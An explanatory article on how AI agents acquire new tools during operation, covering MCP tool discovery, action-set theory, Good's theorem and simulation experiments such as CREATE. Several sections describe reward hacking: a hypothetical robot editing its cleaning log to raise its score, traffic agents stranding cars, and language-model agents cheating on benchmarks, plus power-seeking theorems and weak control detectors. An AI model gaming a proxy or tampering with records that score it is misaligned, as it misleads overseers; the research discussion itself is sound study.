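# How AI agents learn to use new tools while operating, and what this means for generalisation and control

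## What it means for an agent to gain a new tool

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and receiving the result. Examples include a robot that sorts parcels and a language model that books travel by sending requests to airline websites. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and in most current systems the policy is a trained neural network. A tool is anything outside the policy that the agent can use to sense, compute or act, such as a hammer in a robot's gripper or a web service that returns the weather.

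Many agents gain tools after training, sometimes during a task. For example, a technician bolts a depth camera to a robot, a company connects its assistant to a new database, or a coding agent writes a small program and keeps it for later. In each case, the agent's policy has not been trained with the new tool.

### The loop of observation and action

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation with the mathematics of decisions under incomplete information. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the world is in some state s that the agent cannot fully see. The agent receives an observation o from a set Ω of possible observations. Its policy π(a | o) assigns a probability to each action a in the action set A, and the agent takes one of these actions. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), the agent receives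 its next observation, and a reward function R scores the step against the goal. The sequence of observations and actions over a whole run, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, is called a trajectory.

A new sensor enlarges Ω, the set of possible observations. If a kitchen robot that had only a camera gains a thermometer, it can distinguish a hot stove from a cold one that looks the same. Its arm can make only the same movements as before, but the robot can now choose among them based on heat. A new actuator, such as a second gripper, enlarges A, the set of possible actions. A software tool usually enlarges both sets, because the call is a new action and the reply is a new kind of observation. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) represent tool replies as a separate set and add a memory that the agent updates at every step with its observation, its action and the tool's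 reply.

Enlarging the sets on paper does not change the policy. A typical robot controller has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, perhaps one output per motor, so if an engineer adds a motor, no output drives it. Someone has to alter the network or represent actions in a way that allows new ones. Language models already allow new actions because they read and write text. Gao and colleagues treat the actions of a language-model agent as natural language plus its tools, but the network chooses from the same word fragments before and after a tool is added. The model could already write `convert_currency` before it had that tool, but now a program outside the model reacts to the text.

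### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a language-model agent is preparing an expense report for an employee back from Copenhagen. It has one tool for reading receipts and another for filling in the form. Halfway through, it comes to receipts in Danish kroner, while the form requires euros, and the finance department connects a currency converter. The model learns of the converter through a tool description:

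```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount of money at the exchange rate of a given day.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to convert, e.g. 1200"},
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. DKK"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Currency code, e.g. EUR"},
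      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Day of the rate, YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

The application that runs the agent sends this description to the model with its next request. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts such descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes much the same arrangement. The description counts towards the limit on the prompt's length, and the customer pays for it as for any other input.

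With the description in its prompt and a receipt for 1,850 kroner to enter, the model writes a structured call:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "arguments": {"amount": 1850, "from": "DKK", "to": "EUR", "date": "2026-09-14"}
}
```

No conversion has happened yet, because the model never runs anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a request and stops. The application reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the converter or forwards the request to the service that does, and gets a reply, for example 247.90 euros at a rate of 0.134. It then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the call and the reply added at the end. The model takes the figure as its next observation and chooses its next action, here a call to the form-filling tool. The application repeats this process as long as the model's output contains tool calls for it to run.

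The model sees only the converter's description and replies, not its code. If the service adds a two per cent margin that the description does not mention, the agent will file figures that are properly formatted but wrong. OpenAI recommends that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. Its "strict" setting makes calls conform to the declared format, so the amount is a number and no argument is missing. The setting does not prevent the model from entering a Swedish currency code where a Danish one belongs, since both are valid strings.

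The division of labour also matters for control, because the model acts on the outside world only through software that people can inspect. That software can log a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves it.

### How a server announces a new tool

The finance department still has to get its description to the application. The usual route is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a program offers tools to a language-model agent. Its maintainers, in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), report close to half a billion downloads a month for their main software kits. (Automated systems download such kits over and over, so the number of people using them is certainly far smaller.)

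Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. Each program that offers tools is a server, and the host runs a client for each server to handle the connection. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back descriptions like the one above. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The host combines the descriptions from all its servers into one registry for the model.

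The tool list can change while the agent is working. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a client can subscribe to changes by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the kinds of change to report. The server acknowledges the request and keeps the channel open. When the finance department adds its converter, the server sends a short notice that the tool list has changed, without including the converter itself. *Subscriptions*, the protocol's guide for programmers, calls such notices cues to fetch again. The client therefore repeats `tools/list` and finds `convert_currency` in the response. The host can then add the tool's description, which was absent from the previous prompt, to the model's next one.

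A client's tool list can become outdated without producing an error. A server is not allowed to send notices that a client has not asked for, so a client that never subscribes discovers the converter only when it next requests the list. Under the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026), servers also attach a freshness period to their tool lists, and a client can keep using its stored copy until that period ends. A client that loses its connection also misses any notices the server sends before it reconnects. An agent may therefore overlook a tool it has, or call one that no longer exists.

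MCP doesn't specify whether the model should get the new tool. The standard covers the exchange between programs, and the host decides what to do with the result. The previous version of the specification, from Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the application show which tools the model has. It phrases both as "should", which in standards documents marks advice that implementers can depart from with good reason. A tool can also require confirmation, but only if its author builds that in. In an example from the release-candidate notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the server returns the question "Delete 3 files?" in response to a call, and the client has to repeat the call with the answer attached.

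### Who adds the tool, and where the learning stays

In the expense example, a person adds the tool. Someone in finance picked it for a purpose and could read its description, and perhaps its code, before the agent called it.

An agent can also draw tools from a catalogue. Agentic AI Foundation's *100 Tools Down to 3* describes how engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, had loaded hundreds of tools into their agents' prompts, and the agents had begun to choose among them unreliably. In the new design, an agent starts with a single tool, `find_tools`, which takes a category of problem and makes the server swap in the tools for that category. The engineers demonstrated it with an agent for marathon runners. When asked about last year's finish times, the agent requested the "results" category and received `get_marathon_times`. When next asked for a training plan, it made a second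 request, and the server replaced the first tool with `create_training_plan`. People had written and sorted all of these tools, but the agent determined which ones it held at a given moment. The design relied on a session label that the July 2026 version of MCP removed, and on clients responding properly to change notices, which not all do.

An agent can also write a tool itself. If no currency converter had existed, a coding agent could have written a few lines of code to fetch a central bank's published exchange rates, and saved the code for the next report. Quite possibly, no person would read the code before it ran.

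An agent may learn something from using a tool, and that lesson has to be stored somewhere. Suppose a currency converter rejects a receipt dated on a Saturday and returns an error message. The agent then tries Friday's date, which works. By default, this discovery exists only in the prompt and is lost when the conversation ends. If the agent writes "no weekend rates, use Friday" in a file that it reads at the start of each job, the lesson remains available, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Developers may also train the model further on transcripts of such episodes. This stores the lesson in the model's weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, where it can affect every later conversation and nobody can find and delete it as they could a line in a file.

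Gao and colleagues describe an agent as a model ψ, a context C (the prompt and the memory) and a set of tools W. Connecting the converter changes W, and adding its description to the prompt changes C, but ψ stays the same. They call an agent "self-evolving" only if its own experience changes it in a lasting way, so an agent that merely follows a new description in its prompt does not qualify.

### Training, and doing without it

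Developers change the weights by two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example transcripts in which a person or another model uses tools properly, and train the model to imitate them. They adjust the weights to minimise the sum of −log π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is the example's action at step t and hₜ is the transcript before it. This raises π, the probability the model gives to the example's actions. A model trained on a thousand well-written expense reports will tend to write them in the same style, but it will learn little about recovering from errors if the examples contain none.

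In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a scoring procedure assigns each a reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The method can find solutions that no example contained, including unwelcome ones. If the scorer checks only the total of the expense report, an agent that overstates one receipt and understates another by the same amount gets the full reward. The check on the total is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want.

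Developers ordinarily finish both kinds of training before release, and the weights then stay fixed while the agent works. A converter that arrives mid-task comes too late for either, so the model has to rely on the description. Training on a specific tool seems to help. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company publishes its own tool formats for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors more gracefully, than it does with custom tools that do the same thing. It gives no figures, and it has a reason to recommend its own formats. But it also says that the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define themselves, so Claude usually works with tools it has practised less.

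An unseen tool is one that did not occur in the agent's training. Zero-shot use means using such a tool correctly at the first attempt, with no practice or further training, as in the first correct conversion of the Copenhagen receipts. Adaptation means improving with the tool through practice, stored notes or more training, as in the Friday workaround, which was a small adaptation. An experiment that counts only eventual success, after several tries, does not separate the two, although they matter in different circumstances. Needing three attempts to master a converter is a minor nuisance, but needing three attempts to master a tool that sends payments is more serious.

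"Unseen" tools also differ in how unfamiliar they are. A language model was almost certainly trained on the documentation of dozens of currency converters, so only the name and details of this one are new to it. An interface to an unfamiliar laboratory instrument would be a far harder test.

The first question about a new tool is whether the model's skill with old tools carries over to it. The model may have learned in general how to read a tool's description and choose arguments that suit the task, in which case it can use another tool with little extra learning. Or it may have memorised particular formats, and do worse the more a new tool departs from them.

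The other question, about control, is whether the limits people set for an agent's old tools still hold once it has new ones. The company in the example let its agent work unattended because the agent could only read receipts and fill in a form. The converter sends amounts and dates to an outside service, so data now leaves the company even though nobody changed the agent's weights or standing instructions. A rule that forbids certain tools by name would not have stopped this, because nobody had listed the converter. A rule that permits only named tools, which developers can impose with OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, would have blocked the converter until someone approved it, but this would have delayed the report. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, so a checkpoint between agent and server can refuse a call without reading the rest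 of the message. However, a tool's name is a poor guide to what it does, especially if the agent chose the name and wrote the code.

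## Theory: what a larger set of actions does to performance and to control

An agent that gains a tool has a larger set of actions. Reinforcement-learning theory can put an upper bound on how much an agent loses by lacking certain actions, provided that the missing actions resemble those it already has. In decision theory, a perfect reasoner never expects to do worse by gaining an option or a free observation. The people who rely on the agent have no such assurance, because a tool can raise the agent's proxy reward while making the real outcome worse.

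### Actions that arrive in batches

The Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, is a simpler version of the loop in the previous section. The agent sees the full state of the world, and its set of actions never changes. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to a "lifelong" version in which actions arrive in batches. The agent starts with no actions. Before each episode (one run of the task), chance determines whether a new batch arrives and which actions it contains, and the agent keeps the actions it already had. The states and the reward stay the same.

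Each possible action, including those not yet available to the agent, corresponds to a point e in a space with several dimensions. For a robot's movements, the coordinates could be the distances it travels north and east. For tutorial videos in a recommendation system, they could be topic, difficulty and length. The agent receives only labels, such as "action 17", rather than these coordinates, and has to work out from experience which actions are alike.

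If neighbouring points could have completely different effects, experience with old actions would be no help with new ones. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that effects change gradually across the space, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

Σ |T(s′ | s, e₁) − T(s′ | s, e₂)| ≤ ρ‖e₁ − e₂‖, with the sum taken over all next states s′

Here T(s′ | s, e) is the probability that action e takes the world from state s to state s′, the double bars stand for the distance between two actions, and ρ is a constant. With ρ = 0.5, two actions that are 0.1 apart have next-state probabilities that differ by at most 0.05 in total.

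Theorem 1 compares two ideal agents. One has every possible action, and its best policy earns an expected discounted reward of V*. The other has only the actions that have arrived after k batches, and its best policy earns Vₖ. If each reward lies between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ, then

V* − Vₖ ≤ γρεRₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor from the previous section and ε is the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The statement of the theorem in the paper defines ε with available actions only, but the proof in its Appendix B needs the distance from any possible action. The difference matters. A robot that can move north by 10 or 11 centimetres has two available actions close together, yet it has nothing close to a move south.

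The proof starts from the policy of the agent that has every action. Chandak and colleagues replace each action in that policy with the nearest available one, which changes the next-state probabilities by at most ρε at each step. These changes accumulate, because a robot that ends one move in a slightly different place also begins the next move there. Over the discounted future, they shift the share of time spent in the various states by at most γρε/(1 − γ), and each unit of shift reduces reward by at most Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives the bound. The best policy for the available actions is at least as good as this modified policy, so its shortfall is within the same bound.

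With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 4.5. Each step's reward is between −1 and 1, so the total discounted reward is between −10 and 10, since 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Two policies can therefore differ by at most 20, which makes a guarantee of 4.5 useful.

If the agent looks further ahead, with γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 495. Two policies can differ by at most 200, so the theorem no longer excludes anything. The agent may still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. In general, the bound is informative only if ρε is smaller than 2(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, every possible action would need an available action within about 0.04 of it. A useful guarantee for long tasks therefore requires a much denser set of actions.

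Chandak and colleagues also show that if new actions keep coming from every part of the space, ε shrinks towards zero and the gap between the two agents closes. Later actions then add little, because the agent already has a similar one. For example, an assistant with four currency converters would probably gain little from a fifth.

### What the agent has to learn about a new action

Theorem 1 concerns the best policy that exists for a given action set, but the agent still has to find that policy. An ordinary network has fixed outputs, so Chandak and colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first, β, maps the state to a point in the agent's own estimate of the hidden space. The second, φ̂, maps that point to one of the available actions. When a batch of new actions arrives, only φ̂ needs new parameters.

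The agent learns the translation from what its actions do. Suppose a robot carries out action 17 and moves from the door to the sink. A separate network uses the two states to estimate the point in the space that would explain the move, and φ̂ turns this estimate into an action label. Training adjusts the network and φ̂ until the label matches the action the robot took.

Theorem 2 adds the cost of mistakes in this translation. For every state and action, compare the outcomes of the real action with those of the action that φ̂ reconstructs. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, never exceeds δ²/2, the best policy that uses φ̂ falls short of V* by at most

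γ(ρε + δ)Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²

With the earlier figures and δ = 0.05, the bound doubles from 4.5 to 9. Half of the possible loss comes from missing actions and half from the agent's imperfect understanding of the actions it has.

The procedure, called LAICA, divides learning into two phases on this basis. In the adaptation phase, the agent tries available actions at random, records what happens and updates φ̂. This requires no reward signal and usually takes far less data than reinforcement learning. In the policy improvement phase, the agent keeps φ̂ fixed and trains β to earn more reward. LAICA beat two simpler methods in simulations. Trying actions at random is harmless when the actions are steps in a maze, but it would be unacceptable with a payment tool, because the agent would send random payments to learn what the tool does.

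Neither theorem is useful for a tool unlike any earlier one. Suppose a robot that can only drive around a kitchen will later be given an arm. No driving movement has an effect like picking up a cup, so ε is large. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 45ε, which exceeds the maximum difference of 20 once ε is above about 0.44. Once the arm is installed, φ̂ has no similar action to generalise from and has to learn the arm's effects by trial. Chandak and colleagues say they do not expect their method to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones.

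The model also leaves out some of what happens to a language-model agent. Its batches of new actions arrive only between episodes, whereas the currency converter arrived halfway through an expense report. Its set of states is fixed, so it does not cover new sensors. Unlike an agent that sees only "action 17", a language model can read a tool's description before first calling it, which should give it a rough idea of where the tool belongs among those it knows.

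### Why an ideal agent never loses by gaining a tool

An agent that fully understands its tools can ignore the useless ones. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, Π the set of policies available to the agent before a tool arrives, and Π′ the set available afterwards. Every policy in Π is also in Π′, because the agent can choose not to use the new tool. The highest J in Π′ is therefore at least as high as the highest J in Π.

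The same holds for a new sensor if reading it uses no time or other resources. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The kitchen robot with a thermometer illustrates the proof. Suppose the stove is hot with probability 0.3. Wiping a cold stove is worth 10, wiping a hot one is worth −50 because the cloth burns, and waiting is worth 0. Without a thermometer, wiping has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the robot waits.

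Now the robot gets a thermometer that is right nine times out of ten. With probability 0.63 the stove is cold and the thermometer shows "cold", and with probability 0.03 the stove is hot but the thermometer shows "cold". Wiping after a "cold" reading contributes 6.3 − 1.5 = 4.8 to the expected value, while wiping after a "hot" reading contributes 0.7 − 13.5 = −12.8. The robot therefore wipes only after a "cold" reading, which raises its expected value from 0 to 4.8.

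For the general case, let f(j, k) be the contribution of act j when the sensor gives reading k. An agent with the sensor can choose the best act for each reading and gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). An agent without it has to choose one act for all readings and gets maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal only if one act is best for every reading.

The proof assumes that the agent knows how reliable the sensor is, updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the act with the highest expected value. Looking must also be free and must not disturb anything. Software tools often fail these conditions. Even the currency converter took up prompt space and sent data outside the company. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance that the stove is hot somewhere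 between 0.2 and 0.5.

Good compared a signal with no signal, whereas Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares two sources of information. One source counts as more informative if, in every decision problem, it allows all the results that the other allows. This holds whenever someone with the better source could imitate the worse one by adding random noise. A camera with a thermometer is more informative than the camera alone, since the robot can ignore the thermometer.

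The converse also holds. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for problems with two hypotheses, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed a remaining restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. So if a radar cannot imitate a camera, there is some task for which the camera is better, however good the radar is for others. An ideal agent never does worse when the radar is added to the camera, but it may do worse at that task when the radar replaces the camera.

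Real agents lack the knowledge that these proofs assume. Chandak and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't know at first when a new action is useful, so it may try the action at the wrong moments and perform worse. Suppose the kitchen robot earns 5 per job and gains a steam nozzle, which it uses on one job in five. If it picks the wrong jobs and earns −2 on each, its average falls to 3.6. Once it learns which jobs suit the nozzle and earns 9 on those, its average rises to 5.8. The Prime Video agents that chose unreliably among hundreds of tools had a related problem, since an ideal agent would have ignored the irrelevant tools without performing worse.

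### A higher score and a worse result

So far, J has been whatever the agent is trying to maximise, which in practice is usually a proxy reward. When Π grows to Π′, the best attainable proxy reward cannot fall, for the reason given above. The true value of the policy that earns it may fall, because the agent chose that policy for its proxy reward.

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner scores it by the entries in a cleaning log. At first, the robot can either clean or wait. An update then gives it a tool for editing files, including the log. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

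| Option | True value to the owner | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the log (new tool) | −2 | 8 |

Before the update, a robot that maximises the proxy reward cleans the kitchen, and the proxy reward and the true value are both 5. After the update, it edits the log instead. The proxy reward rises to 8, but the true value falls to −2 because the kitchen stays dirty and the owner can no longer trust the log. A robot that maximised the true value would still clean.

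The proxy was perfect for the original two options and did not change. Adding the third option lowers the correlation between proxy and true value across the options from 1 to about −0.14. The owner could have tested the scoring thoroughly before the update without finding any fault.

Most new tools would not cause this harm. A better mop that scored 7 on both proxy reward and true value would benefit everyone. The harm requires an action with a higher proxy reward than cleaning and a lower true value, and an agent that finds this action and selects it for its score. It is debatable whether language-model agents meet the second condition. A model with fixed weights acts on habits from training rather than searching its new action set for the highest reward. The argument applies most directly to agents that continue to train with the new tool, or that plan explicitly to raise a score they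 know about. It applies to other agents only to the extent that training has taught them to look for ways to raise scores in general.

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Switching from cleaning to editing the log does this. Their first theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions by any small amount. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score.

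*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected version of the second theorem, which applies when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies. Apart from a degenerate case, every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. For example, a company might allow its agent to use only a fixed list of approved procedures. A suitable proxy exists for that list, but the company still has to find it, and has to check the proxy again whenever it adds a procedure.

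But unhackability may be too strict a requirement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated scores and specify how low the true reward must fall before behaviour counts as hacking. Under such a definition, a proxy that allows small losses could still be good enough. The log example would count as hacking under any sensible threshold, because the owner ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

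### Testing the argument in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how proxy and true reward change as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations (road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on the proxies and also scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

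One of their experiments comes close to enlarging an action set. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of the cars it controls, and the researchers rounded its choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Halving the step keeps all the old settings and adds new ones in between. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

The fall in true reward fits the argument, but the flat proxy reward fits it less well. In the log example, the robot changes its behaviour because the new option scores higher, whereas these agents ended up with about the same score and a worse result. Perhaps several policies earned nearly the same proxy reward, and finer control made training more likely to end at a bad one. The evidence is also limited to one simulation and one size of network, and no agent received new actions during or after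 training. A finer accelerator is a much smaller change than a new kind of tool.

The COVID simulation tests sensors in a similar way. The agent decides how strict social distancing should be and sees test results instead of the true number of infections. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of restrictions, and the true reward also includes political cost. When the researchers raised the testing rate, which gave the agent a clearer view of the epidemic, its proxy reward stayed similar and its true reward fell slightly. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to an agent's own objective, because this agent's objective did not include political cost.

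The effect was clearest when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the neural network. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Small networks could also have stopped their cars, so the size of the action set did not cause the difference. An agent can therefore have a harmful option long before it is capable enough to find it.

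The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped abruptly at some level of capability. In most cases, proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation even where hacking occurred, so a high correlation in testing is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's action probabilities departed from those of a trusted policy. They tested three such detectors on five tasks. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. New tools would make this method harder to use, because a trusted policy from before a tool arrived never uses it. The detector would therefore treat both good and bad uses of the tool as large departures.

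### Reward hacking with software tools

Later work has looked at language-model agents, whose tools are much more varied than a car's accelerator. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports substantially higher rates of reward hacking among models that had reinforcement learning late in training. The rates also rose with task difficulty and with the number of tasks chained together, and some models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. As in the traffic result, a test at one level of difficulty can miss an exploit that appears at the next. The link with reinforcement learning is an association, so other differences between the models may account for part of it.

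Simple changes to harden the environment reduced hacking by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The changes did not reduce the agents' success at their tasks. Hardening reverses the log example by removing some of the actions that an agent could exploit. If the owner makes the log read-only, the robot's best option is again to clean.

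Tools can also let an agent influence the evidence used to score it. A research agent chooses which web pages to retrieve, and its reward may depend on what those pages contain. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the ways such agents exploit this influence "tool-call hacking". The robot did something similar when it edited the log, though a search tool seems far less risky than a file editor.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that, as an agent gains tools, the share of its behaviour that people can evaluate falls towards zero and reward hacking grows worse without limit. Wang and Huang argue that the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the combinations of tools, while the work of evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. For example, 10 tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950.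 Five checks per tool would be enough to test every pair in the smaller set, but only about a tenth of the pairs in the larger one.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about combinations, which Wang and Huang adopt as an axiom. Many pairs of tools are unrelated. A currency converter and a spelling checker, for example, are unlikely to produce a new kind of failure together. A single rule can also cover many combinations. If the agent cannot write to the log by any route, nobody needs to test every pair of tools that might let it do so. The argument is a good reason to prefer such general limits to checks on each tool, but it does not show that evaluation must fail.

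### Would an agent seek out more tools?

In the examples so far, someone else gave the agent its tools. Turner and colleagues considered whether agents would tend to acquire more options on their own. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), they define the power of a state, roughly, as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open.

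For example, a robot stands at a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to three, and it will stay in the room it picks. If a goal gives each room a random value, independently and from the same range, the best room is on the right for three goals in four. If a key on the right path opens six more rooms, that path leads to nine of the ten rooms and is best for nine goals in ten. For most of these goals, the robot would pick up the key if it could, although no goal gives the key itself any value.

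An action that leads to more power can still be optimal for fewer goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues' own work, action N leads to a state with power 3/4 and action NE to a state with power 2/3, which are the average values of the best of three and the best of two random numbers between 0 and 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that N is optimal for only a third of the goals in its version of the example, a smaller share than NE.

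The theorem assumes optimal policies, but trained policies are not optimal. In the traffic simulation, the small networks let their cars merge, although stopping them would have earned a higher proxy reward. An agent that never encountered keys in training may walk past one, whatever the optimal policy would do. Turner's 2022 follow-up work weakens the optimality requirement. It requires only that the process that selects the policy can be redirected from one goal to another and would pursue each about equally well. This brings the theorem closer to real training, but it still does not predict what a particular trained model will do.

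The result also depends on which goals are possible and how likely each one is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines agents with randomly selected desires and finds some general tendencies, such as favouring choices that leave less to chance and preserving their present desires. But he concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition or technological innovation, the tendencies that matter most here. Critics object that his models contain no actions that resemble gathering resources for later use, so they cannot show whether an agent would do it. Random goals also describe a commercial assistant poorly, because its developers train it towards particular behaviour. They could, for example, reward it for finishing a task with the tools it has.

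Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim, often confused with it, that the agent will therefore pursue power. A second gripper would help almost any warehouse robot, but a robot that has no way to order one, or no concept of ordering, will not try to. For a coding agent, the second claim follows more readily from the first, because the agent can write a tool whenever one would be useful.

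It is not always clear which choice gives an agent more power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may have little predictive value, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If one set of tools contains another, the larger set is at least as useful, whatever the agent's goal. But email access and a robot arm each allow actions that the other does not, so a company that wants to withhold the more dangerous one has to consider what its agent might be trying to do.

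## Simulation experiments with new actions and new sensors

Several groups have tested agents on new actions in simulation by holding back some actions during training, giving them to the agent afterwards and counting how often it succeeds. Experiments on sensors mostly shuffle, copy or remove the agent's existing readings, and hardly any give it a kind of information that it lacked in training.

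### Recording what a tool does before using it

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) wanted an agent that could use unseen tools without further training. Their main test is CREATE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles modelled on the video game *The Incredible Machine*. In one puzzle, a blue ball falls into the scene, and the agent has to place ramps, trampolines, fans and other objects so that the blue ball pushes a red ball to a goal. In each of up to 30 turns, the agent chooses a tool and where to place it on the screen.

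Before the agent attempts any puzzle, a script fires a test ball at each tool 1,024 times, from various positions and at various angles and speeds, and records the ball's path. An encoder network compresses all the recordings of one tool into a vector c of 128 numbers. Jain and colleagues train the encoder together with a second network that uses c to reconstruct the recorded paths, so c comes to hold the properties of the tool that affect the ball. When they plotted the vectors of tools left out of training, tools of the same class, such as cannons or buckets, lay close together.

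The vector c serves the same purpose as the hidden coordinates in Chandak and colleagues' theory, but here the recordings provide an estimate of c before the agent first uses the tool.

Jain and colleagues then train the policy by reinforcement learning. A network f takes the present state s of the puzzle and the vector cᵢ of one available tool, and returns a score for that tool. It does the same for every other available tool, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

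π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ exp f(cⱼ, s), with the sum taken over all tools in the available set A

Suppose the network gives a ramp a score of 2, a trampoline 1 and a bucket 0 (these scores are invented). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probability that the agent picks that tool, which is 0.67 for the ramp, 0.24 for the trampoline and 0.09 for the bucket. If a conveyor belt then becomes available and the network gives it a score of 2.5, its exponential is 12.18 and the total rises to 23.29. The probabilities become 0.52 for the belt, 0.32 for the ramp, 0.12 for the trampoline and 0.04 for the bucket.

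The network scores one tool at a time, so it needed no new output for the belt. A drawback is that a tool's score cannot depend on which other tools are available, even though some tools are useful only in combination. In the standard version, a separate network also chooses the position using only the state as input, not the tool the agent has picked.

If every training tool is available in every episode, the agent tends to rely on a few of them. Jain and colleagues therefore give it a different random subset of tools in each episode, and add a small bonus for spreading its choices across tools. Without the random subsets, the agent did better with the training tools but worse with unseen ones.

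### How well the agent used unseen tools

CREATE has 12 puzzles and 2,111 tools. Jain and colleagues used about half the tools for training, a quarter for tuning the method and a quarter for the final test. In the main experiments, the test tools belonged to the same classes as the training tools but differed in a property such as angle, with at least 15 degrees between any two. For example, an unseen tool might be a ramp with a new slope.

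The agent did better with unseen tools than the alternatives Jain and colleagues tried. One alternative was an ordinary agent with fixed outputs. Whenever it chose a training tool, the software replaced that tool with the unseen tool whose vector was most similar. This agent did well in training and poorly in the test. Chandak and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 makes the same kind of substitution, which reduces performance only slightly if the two actions have similar effects. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor result to the fact that distance between vectors does not reflect which differences matter for the task. For instance, two ramps with similar vectors could send the ball to opposite sides of an obstacle. Their own network can learn which differences matter because it receives the state of the puzzle together with each tool's vector.

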